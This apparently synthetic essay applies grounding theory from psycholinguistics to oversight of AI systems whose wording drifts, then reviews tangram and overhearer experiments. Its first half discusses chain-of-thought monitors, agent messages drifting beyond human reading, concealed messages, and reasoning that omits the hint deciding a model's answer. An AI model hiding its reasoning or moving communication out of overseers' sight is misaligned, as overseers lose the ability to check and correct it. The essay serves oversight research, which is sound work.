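# Grounding theory and human oversight of AI systems whose vocabulary drifts

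## AI overseers, the text they read, and how its vocabulary drifts

Grounding theory, from the psychology of language, describes how people make sure they have understood one another. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set it out in 1991. A speaker says something, the listener gives some sign of having understood it, and the two repair any misunderstanding. The theory grew out of conversation between people, but it is now also relevant to the oversight of AI systems. An overseer, the person responsible for judging and correcting what an AI system does, has to judge its work largely by reading what it writes.

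Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and believe they share. Two colleagues who both remember last week's failure can say "the server" and be understood, while a newcomer has to ask which one. Vocabulary drift is a change in an AI model's words, their meanings or its notation away from those its readers know. It raises the question of whether an overseer and a model can keep referring to the same things when only the model's terms change.

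People face a milder form of the problem. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, points out that the ways people express and interpret meaning are private and can drift apart without either party noticing. But people catch much of the resulting misunderstanding in conversation, where, according to a finding Abbaschian cites, they begin a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. An overseer can also begin a repair when the model is addressing them, but an overseer who reads text meant for someone else, or for no one, is an overhearer and has no turn in which to ask.

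### How training shapes what a model writes

A language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers on a very large body of writing until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Right after pretraining, the model writes more or less as people do, because people wrote most of the text it learned from.

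Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model usually writes at some length before it answers, producing reasoning text, also called the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out a long enough series of dependent steps only by writing intermediate results in this text and reading them back.

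*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually plain example of such training. The model R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times and was rewarded for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the right tags. Training then compared each attempt with its group, using the formula A = (r − m) / s, where r is the attempt's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose every attempt uses the tags correctly and 4 of the 16 reach the right answer. Counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word of a correct attempt receives the same +1.73, whether the attempt is written in careful English or in fragments no person could follow.

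A reward for correct answers puts no direct pressure on wording, which affects the reward only as far as it helps or hinders the answer. DeepSeek's training procedure for R1-Zero did include a term that held the model close to an earlier version of itself. But the term had a small weight, and DeepSeek replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the model could still drift gradually. R1-Zero's reasoning ended up hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

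Indirect pressures remain. Pretraining leaves models with a strong tendency to use ordinary language, and Korbak and colleagues say this is why people can still read reasoning text by default. Rewarding brevity has the opposite effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words and had another model grade how complete and readable the reasoning was. The average grade on a set of hard science questions fell modestly but quickly, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 within 200 training steps. Anwar and colleagues say the underlying mismatch is that training shapes the reasoning text to help produce a high-reward output, while whoever monitors the model later uses that text for a different purpose.

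### Who each text is for

An overseer may have four kinds of text to read. The simplest is a chat reply, which is addressed to a user who can ask what a word meant. But asking is less useful when the question is about the reasoning behind the reply. In its guide to the output format of its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) separates the answer from the reasoning, which users are not supposed to see. It tells developers that they should normally drop the reasoning before the next turn once the model has given its final answer. If a user then asks about a step in that reasoning, the model no longer has it in context and can only reconstruct it.

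Reports that follow long unattended work are harder for the reader to understand. An agent writes these reports. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent as a language model inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the outcome. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's models, describes runs that last for days while the user is away and cannot answer questions. The person who reads the final report saw none of the work, and can ask questions only after the agent has spent hours or days acting on labels it coined. By then, the agent and the reader have had none of the dozens of chances to correct each other that two people talking would have had.

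Reasoning text isn't addressed to anyone. The model uses it in its own later steps, and training never scored it for how well it informed a reader. Developers often use an AI monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Neither the monitor nor the person using it ordinarily questions the model; Korbak and colleagues list monitors that interrogate the agent as an idea for future research. Outsiders may not see the reasoning text. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic supplies only a summary of the reasoning, and a prompt that tells the model to reproduce the reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal.

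Agents also write notes to each other. In a post about software that builds applications without human help, an engineer at Anthropic described a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it, which communicated through files. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They went back and forth until they agreed. This exchange resembles grounding, but no human took part in it. The engineer read the evaluator's logs afterwards, looked for judgments that differed from a person's, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. Those changes could correct its behaviour without establishing what a phrase in the logs had meant.

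According to Reid and colleagues, one failure that could undermine oversight is communication between agents drifting until humans can no longer read it. In the extreme case, two agents exchange internal numerical data and no words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that a shared code lets bystanders read an exchange, a benefit these agents give up for bandwidth.

### Five things that get called drift

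*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, divides linguistic drift into compression, language mixing, alien language and jargon. It separates these from steganography, in which ordinary-looking text carries a concealed message. For questions about common ground, it helps to divide these cases slightly differently, by what the reader lacks. Suppose an agent is repairing a payroll program whose total for March is three cents too low because the program rounds each wage before adding them up.

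| Kind of drift | Invented example | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Newly coined term | "March is another penny-shear." | The agent's own label for rounding too early |
| Ordinary word with a new sense | "The March total is settled." | "Settled" has come to mean "set aside, unchecked" |
| Compressed shorthand | "Mar −3c: rnd<sum, swap, rerun" | March is three cents low because rounding precedes adding; swap the steps and run again |
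| Mixed languages or symbols | "Rounding comes 在求和之前, ∴ Σ is low." | Rounding comes before summing, so the sum is low |
| Repetition | "total total settle overlook overlook total" | Possibly nothing |

A reader who meets "penny-shear" knows at once that they don't understand it, and a definition solves the problem. A familiar word used in a new sense, such as "settled", is more dangerous because the reader already has a meaning for it and no reason to ask. A glossary helps only if someone suspects that the word needs an entry. A better check is whether both sides apply the word to the same familiar examples. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this with AI agents. It tests them on shared events, certifies a term only if their disagreement stays within a bound, and repeats the test to detect changes in meaning. Disagreement fell by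 72 to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. However, those trials involved only machines, and the method needs events that both parties can observe, which may be scarce when a person reads a model's reasoning about an abstract problem.

Shorthand needs to be expanded into full sentences, but the expansion cannot recover a step that the model left out, and fluent wording may hide the gap. If a length penalty caused the shorthand, the developer may do better to change the penalty.

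An overseer needs a translator to read reasoning that mixes languages. Developers can also train against the mixing. DeepSeek did this when it produced R1, the successor to R1-Zero, by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. The text became more readable, but the model's performance dropped slightly. That reward would not fix the other problems in the payroll example. "The March total is settled" would earn the full reward because all its words are English, and the string of repetitions would earn it too.

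Repeated text needs to be tested by experiment before anyone tries to interpret it, because it may have no content, and a paraphrase would then invent some. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a pseudonymous essay (1a3orn, 2025), lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and suggests deleting the odd words to see how performance changes. Performance should fall a great deal if the words belong to a new and more efficient language, somewhat if they are filler that helps the model get unstuck, and little or not at all if they are an accident of training. Such an accident could arise in R1-Zero's training because a mistake in the middle of a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the good reasoning around it.

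It also matters whether the vocabulary changed during a run or during training. If an agent coins "penny-shear" in the second hour of a run, a patient overseer can probably find what prompted the term in the agent's earlier text. The term disappears when the run ends unless the agent saves it in its notes. A word whose meaning shifted over thousands of training steps has no first use to look up, so the overseer can only infer the new meaning from how the model uses the word.

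### Legibility and faithfulness

All of these remedies make text more legible, meaning easier for a reader to follow, but they do not make it faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade legibility from 0 to 4, based on whether the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. A text can score 4 for legibility and still be confused, or contain nothing useful about the final answer. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required. A complete proof in a language the user does not know gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. They use a human reader as the standard because they think this gives a lower bound, since an AI monitor might follow text that a person cannot.

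They leave faithfulness out, because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it directly with the text. Researchers test it indirectly. Some cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. Others plant a hint in the question and, when a model uses it, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier faithfulness results as low as 25% for a Claude model and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Emmons and colleagues measured R1's legibility at 99.2% of the maximum. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differed and the legibility figure covers only correct answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also finds R1 much less readable. Still, strange vocabulary alone cannot explain the low faithfulness figures, because a model can write in plain English and leave out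 the hint that decided its answer.

A model may also rely on notes that are cramped and hard to read. In practice, faithfulness and readability sometimes improve together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training models to make real use of their stated reasoning also tended to make that reasoning easier to read. But an overseer has to check the two properties separately. Asking the payroll agent what it means by "settled" may establish that it never checked the March total. Knowing the agent's vocabulary does not establish whether that was why it closed the job, which is a question about its computation.

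## How people establish mutual understanding, according to Clark and Brennan

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, treat conversation as something people do together, like playing a piano duet. Two pianists must both know which Mozart piece they are playing, and each must adjust to the other's tempo. A speaker and a listener likewise depend on their common ground, which they must update with each thing they say. The process of updating it is called grounding.

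### Asking a question takes two people

Clark and Brennan's main example comes from a collection of recorded English conversations. A speaker they call Alan says, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a car", stumbling over the last word. Barbara replies, "have a car?" She answers no only after Alan says "yeah".

In Clark and Brennan's sense of the word, Alan had asked Barbara his question only once she understood it well enough to answer it. Her reply when he uttered it shows that she did not yet know what he wanted to find out. They therefore disagree with the standard view of speech acts, on which he asked the question when he uttered it.

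Clark and Brennan take the steps from a model that Clark and Edward Schaefer published in 1989, in which every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, A offers B an utterance, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding it, A can believe that she does. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that A will also believe she understands once he notices that evidence. Alan's words were only a presentation. Barbara's "have a car?" began the acceptance phase, but it was also a small presentation, which Alan accepted with "yeah". Contributions can nest inside one another like this to any depth.

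When an utterance ends, the listener may believe she is in one of four states. In state 0 she didn't notice that anyone spoke, in state 1 she noticed that someone spoke, in state 2 she heard the words correctly, and in state 3 she understood what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have thought she was in state 3 for the first part of Alan's question and state 2 for the end, so she asked only about the end. Someone who comes across the payroll agent's "penny-shear" knows they are in state 2, while someone who takes "settled" in its usual sense wrongly believes they are in state 3.

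People never understand each other perfectly, so they aim to meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The speaker and listener must mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Because the criterion concerns belief, two colleagues who both think "settled" is clear have met it, even if they mean different things by the word.

### Evidence of understanding

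Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. Many accounts of language hold instead that speakers only watch for signs of trouble and otherwise assume the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan think this would often lead speakers to conclude they had been understood with little justification, because a listener who has misunderstood without realising it raises no objection, just like one who has understood. Positive evidence usually takes one of three forms.

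Acknowledgements, such as "uh huh", "yeah", "gosh" and nods, are the most obvious evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan follow the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff in arguing that a listener who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to start a repair, which implies that she thinks she has understood so far.

A relevant next turn is better evidence of understanding than a simple acknowledgment because its content can reveal a misunderstanding. An answer, for example, shows how the listener interpreted the question. When Groucho Marx tells Chico he would like him to meet Mr. Jones, Chico agrees and asks where. Chico doesn't notice the misunderstanding, but his question shows Groucho that he took the introduction as a request to meet Mr. Jones somewhere else.

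Continued attention is the most basic form of evidence that a listener understands. Speakers watch whether their listeners are still attending, and will sometimes begin a sentence, see the listener start to turn towards them, and begin it again. If the listener looks puzzled or turns away, the speaker knows that something needs fixing.

Relevant next turns and continued attention give positive evidence of understanding without a separate presentation, which prevents an infinite regress. If Barbara's "uh huh" were a presentation that Alan had to accept with more words, Barbara would have to accept those words in turn, and neither could ever stop. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, someone reads out a library book's number, "F six two". The other person repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thank you. The thanks show that the "yes" got through and also move the conversation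 on, so they need no separate acceptance.

The computer scientist David Traum builds dialogue systems, which must constantly decide whether the other party has understood. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, he finds Clark and Schaefer's 1989 model hard to use for this purpose. The model ranks five kinds of evidence of understanding from strongest to weakest: repeating the words, demonstrating what one took them to mean, acknowledging them, starting the relevant next contribution, and continuing to pay attention. To avoid an endless chain of acceptances, Clark and Schaefer added that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. Traum objects that the required evidence must eventually shrink to nothing, and that the model gives no way to tell cases that need very little evidence from those that need none. He also doubts the ranking, since a person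 can repeat words without understanding them.

Traum's most useful objection is that a relevant next turn doesn't always show understanding, since someone who carries on may have missed the last remark altogether. He proposes checking whether the next turn would have made just as much sense without that remark. Suppose a user tells the payroll agent to leave March open until she has checked the bank file, and the agent replies that it will run April next. That reply is weak evidence that the agent registered the instruction, because April comes after March anyway. If the agent asks which bank file she means, the evidence is much stronger, because the question would make no sense without her instruction.

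It can also be unclear where a presentation ends. Traum imagines one person saying "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". These are two contributions if the listener says "ok" after each part, but only one if the listener waits until the end. Nobody can tell how many there will be after hearing only the first part.

Traum's model labels each utterance as it arrives. An utterance can start a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgement or cancel it. An acknowledgement makes the content count as grounded and needs no acknowledgement itself. Either party can still reopen the content later, so "grounded" means only the best current guess. Traum concedes that a simple choice between grounded and ungrounded leaves out degrees of understanding. His changes make grounding theory easier to apply turn by turn and keep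 its central claim that evidence of understanding has to come from the person addressed.

### Least collaborative effort

Under an older principle, speakers should make no more effort than they need to be easily understood. The philosopher Paul Grice expressed it as advice to be brief and to give as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. Clark and Brennan object that this assumes speakers produce complete, flawless utterances. Real speakers are short of time, make mistakes, and often don't know what their listener would recognise. One speaker in an experiment described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the listener to confirm the description or suggest a better one. More planning might not have helped, because only the listener knew which description they would recognise.

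Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed in *Referring as a collaborative process* that people instead minimise their joint effort. Clark and Brennan define this as the work both parties do from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. Suppose a speaker would need ten seconds to plan a perfect description and the listener one second to accept it, for a total of eleven seconds. If the speaker gives a rough description in two seconds and the pair then spend three seconds on question and answer, they finish in five.

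The principle also explains why people prefer to correct their own mistakes, and to do so before anyone asks. A listener who points out a mistake usually needs an extra turn, and the speaker then has to accept the correction.

People take more trouble when their purpose depends on identifying the right object. A listener may offer an alternative description. When someone in the recordings mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the listener asks whether the speaker means Joe Wright. People may also point. Someone who has to name a flower's colour first points to a flower in the photograph to check that it is the right one. Speakers can also present information in instalments. An expert teaching someone to assemble a pump mentions "the small blue cap we talked about before" and waits for a "yeah" before explaining where to put it. When exact wording matters, people repeat it. Callers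 to British directory enquiries repeated the number more than 70% of the time.

### Whose effort do people save?

The linguist Bethan Davies argues that speakers save their own effort, sometimes to their partner's disadvantage. For *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2006), Davies analysed 32 recorded conversations among 16 people. In each conversation, one person described a route for a partner to draw on a slightly different map. About eight of every eleven landmarks appeared on both maps, so each person had information the other needed. Davies scored the drawn routes for errors and coded both what the speakers did and what they failed to do when the situation called for it.

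Routes were more accurate when the two people shared the demanding work more evenly, such as asking new questions and suggesting where the route might go (a correlation of 0.82). None of the measures of total effort predicted accuracy. Routes also had more errors when speakers left out useful steps, such as introducing a landmark before using it in an instruction. Davies concludes that individuals decide how much effort to make, and that one person's effort can't make up for a partner who won't match it.

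The link between equal effort and accuracy does not support one principle over the other, because Davies derives the same prediction from both. The link between omissions and errors is also less surprising than it looks, because Davies listed the omissions by looking for points where conversations had run into trouble.

Davies's case therefore depends heavily on an earlier experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, which tested the grounding criterion directly. Pairs of participants worked out a route together, each person using a map of the same city centre with half the squares blocked out. Wilkes-Gibbs told some participants to learn the route well enough to direct a driver, and others only to estimate how long the drive would take. Everyone then reproduced the route on a complete map. Pairs in which both people had the demanding goal talked longest but were no more accurate than pairs in which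 both had the easy one. Mixed pairs did worse than either, and the members with the demanding goal did particularly badly.

Wilkes-Gibbs thought these members had been flexible and adapted to their partners. Davies replies that flexibility should not have left them worse off, and thinks their partners were unwilling to do more. In *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, Davies adds that the length of an utterance is a poor measure of effort, so shorter conversations do not show that a pair did less work overall.

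The best evidence on the other side comes from Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They compared 2,053 requests for repair from informal conversation in 12 languages. People tended to ask the most specific question they could, such as "Who?" or "She had a boy?", even though they could have saved effort by saying "Huh?" and leaving the speaker to repeat everything. The vaguest requests averaged 3.7 characters and the most specific 13.0. On average, the request and its answer together were about as long as the utterance that had caused the trouble. Davies's objection applies here too, because these are measurements of length. A specific question may also get the listener a quicker answer, but listeners still regularly did more than the minimum.

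Experiments on movement have not settled the argument. Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality in Joint Action*, had pairs move an object across a touchscreen and found that they chose paths that minimised their combined movement. But shorter paths also take less time. Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by letting both people drag objects at once, which doubled the effort without doubling the time. Participants favoured the closer, quicker goal even when it took more total effort. Their choices did not depend on whether they or their partner would have to do the work alone, so they weren't simply reducing their own effort.

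All of these accounts give people a reason to shorten what they say, but they differ on whether speakers will stop when shortening makes things hard for the listener. Training a language model with a length penalty can also favor short text at the reader's expense. The penalty depends on how many words the model writes and not on how long a reader takes to understand them, so the pressure is closer to Davies's principle than to Clark and Brennan's.

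### Is "sufficient for current purposes" too elastic?

The grounding criterion might seem to predict nothing, because a defender of the theory can use it to explain any conversation afterwards. If two people talk briefly and misunderstand each other, the defender can say that their criterion was low, and if they talk for an hour, that it was high.

Researchers can avoid this by setting the purpose before the conversation begins, as Wilkes-Gibbs did. If her pairs with the demanding goal had talked no longer than the others, that would have counted against the theory. They did talk longer, but they did not draw better maps. Her result supports the claim that purpose affects how much people say, but not the claim that a higher criterion brings better understanding. Davies raises another difficulty for the theory, which does not explain why a criterion would change partway through a task. Speakers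 in the map task took fewer risks as they gained experience, although their purpose had not changed.

An overseer can also set a criterion in advance that tests whether she understands a word, rather than relying on her own impression that she does. For example, she might require herself to sort 20 monthly payroll totals into those the agent would call "settled" and those it would not, with at most one mistake.

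Traum points out that the criterion combines two separate questions, how much understanding is enough and how important it is to reach that level. His rough formula for whether one more act of grounding is worthwhile is, in simplified notation, U = K × (G₁ − G₀) / C. K is how much the content needs grounding, G₀ and G₁ are how well grounded it is before and after the act, and C is the cost of the act.

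Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to ask an agent what it means by "settled". With invented numbers, let K be 10, and let her question raise G from 0.3 to 0.9. If asking takes 1 unit of effort, U is 6. If the agent has already spent three days building on the March total, and answering properly means redoing part of that work, the effort might be 20 units, and U would fall to 0.3. Asking is then much less worthwhile, even though the word matters just as much.

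### How the medium changes the cost

Clark and Brennan predict that people will use whichever techniques take the least joint effort in the medium they have. They identify eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, and the listener bears the costs of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven, which come from starting a conversation, delaying, timing things badly, changing speakers, showing or pointing to things, making mistakes, and repairing them.

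Reducing one grounding cost often increases another. A letter writer can spend an hour on a sentence because the recipient doesn't notice the delay. A speaker who pauses too long loses the listener, so speakers settle for rough sentences and repair them. In a study of pump assembly that Clark and Brennan discuss, tutors on the telephone typically got the student to identify a part and waited for confirmation before saying what to do with it. Tutors who typed identified the part and gave the instruction in a single message, because changing turns took more effort. Traum reports a similar contrast. In one set of spoken planning conversations, over 93% of substantive turns drew a response that helped with grounding, compared with only 41% of messages in a typed virtual world with a shared whiteboard.

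Clark and Brennan compare media using eight properties that they call constraints. The table gives their definitions and their scores for face-to-face conversation. The other three columns apply the definitions to AI systems, which their chapter does not discuss.

| Constraint | Meaning | Talk face to face | Typed chat with a model | Report after a long run | Log of reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
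| Copresence | Both share the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives roughly as the other produces | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns cannot get out of order | Yes | Yes | No | Does not apply |
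| Reviewability | The recipient can go back over the message | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can revise privately before sending | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these scores depend on the product. Chat is cotemporal when the text appears while the model is producing it. It is partly revisable because the user can edit a message before sending it and many models work through a problem before they reply. Neither side can take back words the other has read. Sequentiality doesn't apply to the log because its reader doesn't take turns. Developers can run a monitor on reasoning text as it appears, which would make the log cotemporal without letting the reader reply.

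Apart from that partial score, chat with a model has the same profile as the typed conferences that Clark and Brennan scored in 1991. A report has the same profile as a letter or an email. The log has only reviewability. It also falls outside their comparison, which covers two-way personal media and excludes one-way media such as books, and unlike a book, it is not written for readers.

The scores affect which repairs are possible. Face to face, a listener can interrupt mid-word, look puzzled or point. In a chat, the user has to wait for the reply but can then offer an alternative description, such as "By penny-shear, do you mean rounding too early?" The model can confirm or correct this description before anything else depends on the term.

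The reader of a report can ask the same question, but only once the work is finished. Clark and Brennan say that repairs started by the recipient take much more effort in media that are not cotemporal, so writers should revise before they send. For a report, that would mean replacing the agent's own labels with ordinary words. The agent has to guess which labels the reader doesn't know, because she gave no evidence of understanding or confusion during the run. Her silence afterwards is just as hard to interpret. Clark and Brennan note that someone who doesn't answer an email may not have received, read or understood it, or may have chosen not to reply.

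A reader and a model cannot repair misunderstandings through a log. The model may correct itself partway through, but it does so to help with its own later steps, not because a reader was confused. The reader has to infer a term's meaning from how the model uses it, or ask the model in a separate conversation, where the answer may only be a reconstruction of what the term meant.

### Three predictions

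If the theory is right, partners who refer to the same things repeatedly should develop shorthand. Once a listener has accepted a description, it is part of their common ground, and a shorter version will often meet the grounding criterion with less effort. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) write that experiments had already confirmed the theory's predictions for repeated references. Davies's map conversations did not get shorter with practice, but those speakers were repeating a kind of task more than its content. The prediction therefore applies to things that keep coming up, such as a rounding error that an agent meets every month. It fails if partners keep using full descriptions of familiar things.

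Addressees who can reply should keep up with the shorthand, because each shorter form is a new presentation, and an addressee who doesn't recognise it can ask for the longer one. Davies's criticism applies more strongly to this prediction, because people who are able to ask may not be willing to make the effort. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that people in online discussions commonly start repairs but often don't finish them. The prediction is wrong if addressees in an experiment lose track of the shorthand as badly as people who cannot reply.

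If Clark and Brennan are right, readers who cannot reply will understand less than the addressee, even when they can read every word. The speaker looks for evidence that the addressee understands and moves on once the addressee has accepted a term, whether or not anyone else has followed. A fair test must give addressees and readers the same words from the beginning, because readers who start late also lack the earlier conversation. If readers of the complete exchange understand it as well as the addressee does, being able to reply matters less than Clark and Brennan suppose.

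Extending this last prediction to reasoning text requires an additional assumption. The theory describes an outsider who misses terms that two partners have settled between them, but a model writing out its reasoning has no partner. Nobody has to accept its terms, so the theory doesn't limit how far they can drift, though it also doesn't imply that they must.

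## Experiments with people: how pairs form private shorthand and why outsiders lose it

### How a description gets shorter

The usual test of whether partners develop shorthand uses tangrams, black silhouettes made from the same seven geometric pieces in different arrangements. Tangrams have no established names, so partners must find a way to describe them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested eight pairs of Stanford students. The partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a particular order and told the other, the matcher, how to reproduce it. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

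Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

One director began by calling a figure "sort of like an angel flying away or something" and mentioning its two arms. The director left out the arms in the second round and said only "the, uh, flying one" in the third. In the fourth round, the director mentioned the angel again but not the flying, and by the sixth said just "the angel". Another director shortened "the guy in a sleeping bag" to "Sleeping bag". A newcomer who heard only the short version might look for a bag instead of a person.

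Directors often left out a figure's geometry, which an outsider could have checked. In the first round, they gave both a resemblance and the geometry, such as a diamond on top of a long column, for 42% of the figures. By the sixth round, 77% of their references gave only a resemblance, such as "the angel", which helps only someone who can see the figure that way. A few references, such as "the one we got confused on last time", gave no clue to the figure's appearance.

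The number of figures left to choose from does not alone explain how many words directors used. That number fell from 12 to 1 in every round, so if directors had used only as many words as they needed to tell the remaining figures apart, their descriptions should have shortened just as steeply each time. Instead, descriptions shortened by about 4.6 words with each successive position in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth. By then, directors were relying on names that the matcher had already accepted, and these stayed about the same length however many figures remained.

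Some of the shortening came from directors becoming more fluent, not from private names. They corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and 6 times in the sixth. Matchers also needed less help, asking for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer used early versions of this task to test whether the listener's replies matter. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, their 1964 study found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if listeners could reply. But Catchpole's doctoral thesis, *Interaction in dialogue* (2006), reports that in the 1966 study speakers shortened their descriptions even without feedback, though they did so more when they received it.

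Catchpole's own experiment weakens the case further. Speakers described the same tangrams repeatedly, some to a partner they could hear and some to one they couldn't. Those who could hear their partner used fewer words overall. But when Catchpole compared only a speaker's first turn on each figure, feedback made little or no difference to how much the descriptions shrank with repetition. Speakers in both conditions also reused their earlier words to a similar extent.

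People can therefore settle on their own terms without anyone accepting them. This is the closest human parallel to a model writing reasoning text, although Catchpole's speakers knew someone was listening. It suggests that a stable private vocabulary may develop even without a partner.

### Agreements with particular partners

In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed that partners who settle on a name for a thing have also agreed on a way of seeing it. They called this agreement a conceptual pact. A speaker who calls a figure "the angel" is proposing that both people treat it as an angel, and the listener may accept or refuse.

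Brennan and Clark tested the idea with pictures of everyday objects. When a set included several kinds of shoe, a director had to say something like "loafer" to pick out the right one. They then changed the set so that it contained only one shoe, and "shoe" would have been enough. Directors often kept saying "loafer". This is hard to explain if people choose the simplest term that identifies an object, since "shoe" is simpler and more common.

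Directors were more likely to return to the ordinary word when their partner changed. If they had said "loafer" only because they had just been using it, they would have kept saying it to the new partner too. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people describing tangrams similarly went back to fuller descriptions for a newcomer. People who do this are treating the short name as something only their old partner shares.

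Psychologists disagree about whether listeners also tie a name to the person who used it. In a 2003 study, Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan had a speaker establish a name for an object with a listener and then switch to a new name for no apparent reason. Listeners were slow to find the object after the switch, but not when a different speaker used the new name. Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar had reported a conflicting result in 2002. Their listeners found objects faster when they already knew a name for them, and they benefited just as much when the speaker could not have known that they knew it. Barr and Keysar concluded that listeners use a familiar name because it is available, without working out whether the speaker shares it.

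An overseer who behaves like Barr and Keysar's listeners may misread reports when she moves between AI systems. If she has learned from one agent that "settled" means "checked and closed", she may read the word that way in another agent's report, even though she and the second agent never established that meaning.

Partners can also begin with very different knowledge. In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Clark asked pairs of people to arrange pictures of New York City landmarks. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't. Participants worked out almost immediately how much their partner knew and adjusted the names and descriptions they used. Novices began using the names that experts gave them, which made the later conversation more efficient.

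The replies gave them much of the information they needed. If a director mentions the Citicorp Building and the matcher asks whether that is the one with the slanted top, the director learns that the matcher can recognise the building but doesn't know its name, and the matcher learns the name.

### Hearing every word is not enough

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark tested whether an overhearer understands a conversation as well as the person being spoken to. Pairs arranged tangrams in the usual way while another person, who could hear them but not speak to them, tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers placed fewer figures correctly than the addressees did, even when they had heard the whole conversation from the beginning. This suggests that understanding a conversation takes more than hearing the words and knowing the language.

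Schober and Clark let some overhearers start and stop a tape of the conversation as often as they liked, and Catchpole reports that this did not seem to help. The pace of the conversation therefore may not explain why overhearers struggled, even though a director goes on to the next figure when the matcher is ready, and an overhearer may still be looking for the last one. Rereading a log at leisure may likewise not make up for being unable to ask about it.

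Catchpole reports that Schober and Clark attributed the addressee's advantage to working with the speaker, establishing that each has understood the other, and finding a way of seeing the figure that suits both. If a director says "the angel" and the matcher can't see one, she can say so, and the director may point out the wings or accept her suggestion that the figure looks more like a kite. If she does see an angel, she says "okay" and the director moves on. An overhearer who can't see the angel then gets no further help, because the pair have no reason to keep discussing the figure.

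Overhearers did even worse if they began listening in the third round. By then, a pair has usually replaced its long descriptions with short ones, and late listeners have missed the long descriptions that gave the short ones their meaning. In the angel example from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, someone who joined in the third round would first have heard "the, uh, flying one", with no mention of an angel or arms. An overseer who opens an agent's log on the second day of a run is in the same position, except that she can usually read the earlier entries.

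Boyce and colleagues measured how much these disadvantages matter. They showed outsiders transcripts of online tangram games played by text chat and asked them to pick the figure under discussion from a set of 12. In one experiment, 60 people read transcripts from the first and last rounds of 40 games, in mixed order. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Transcripts from the last round were slightly harder on average, but the results were also consistent with no difference. A second experiment, with different kinds of games, found a clearer drop in accuracy for the last round.

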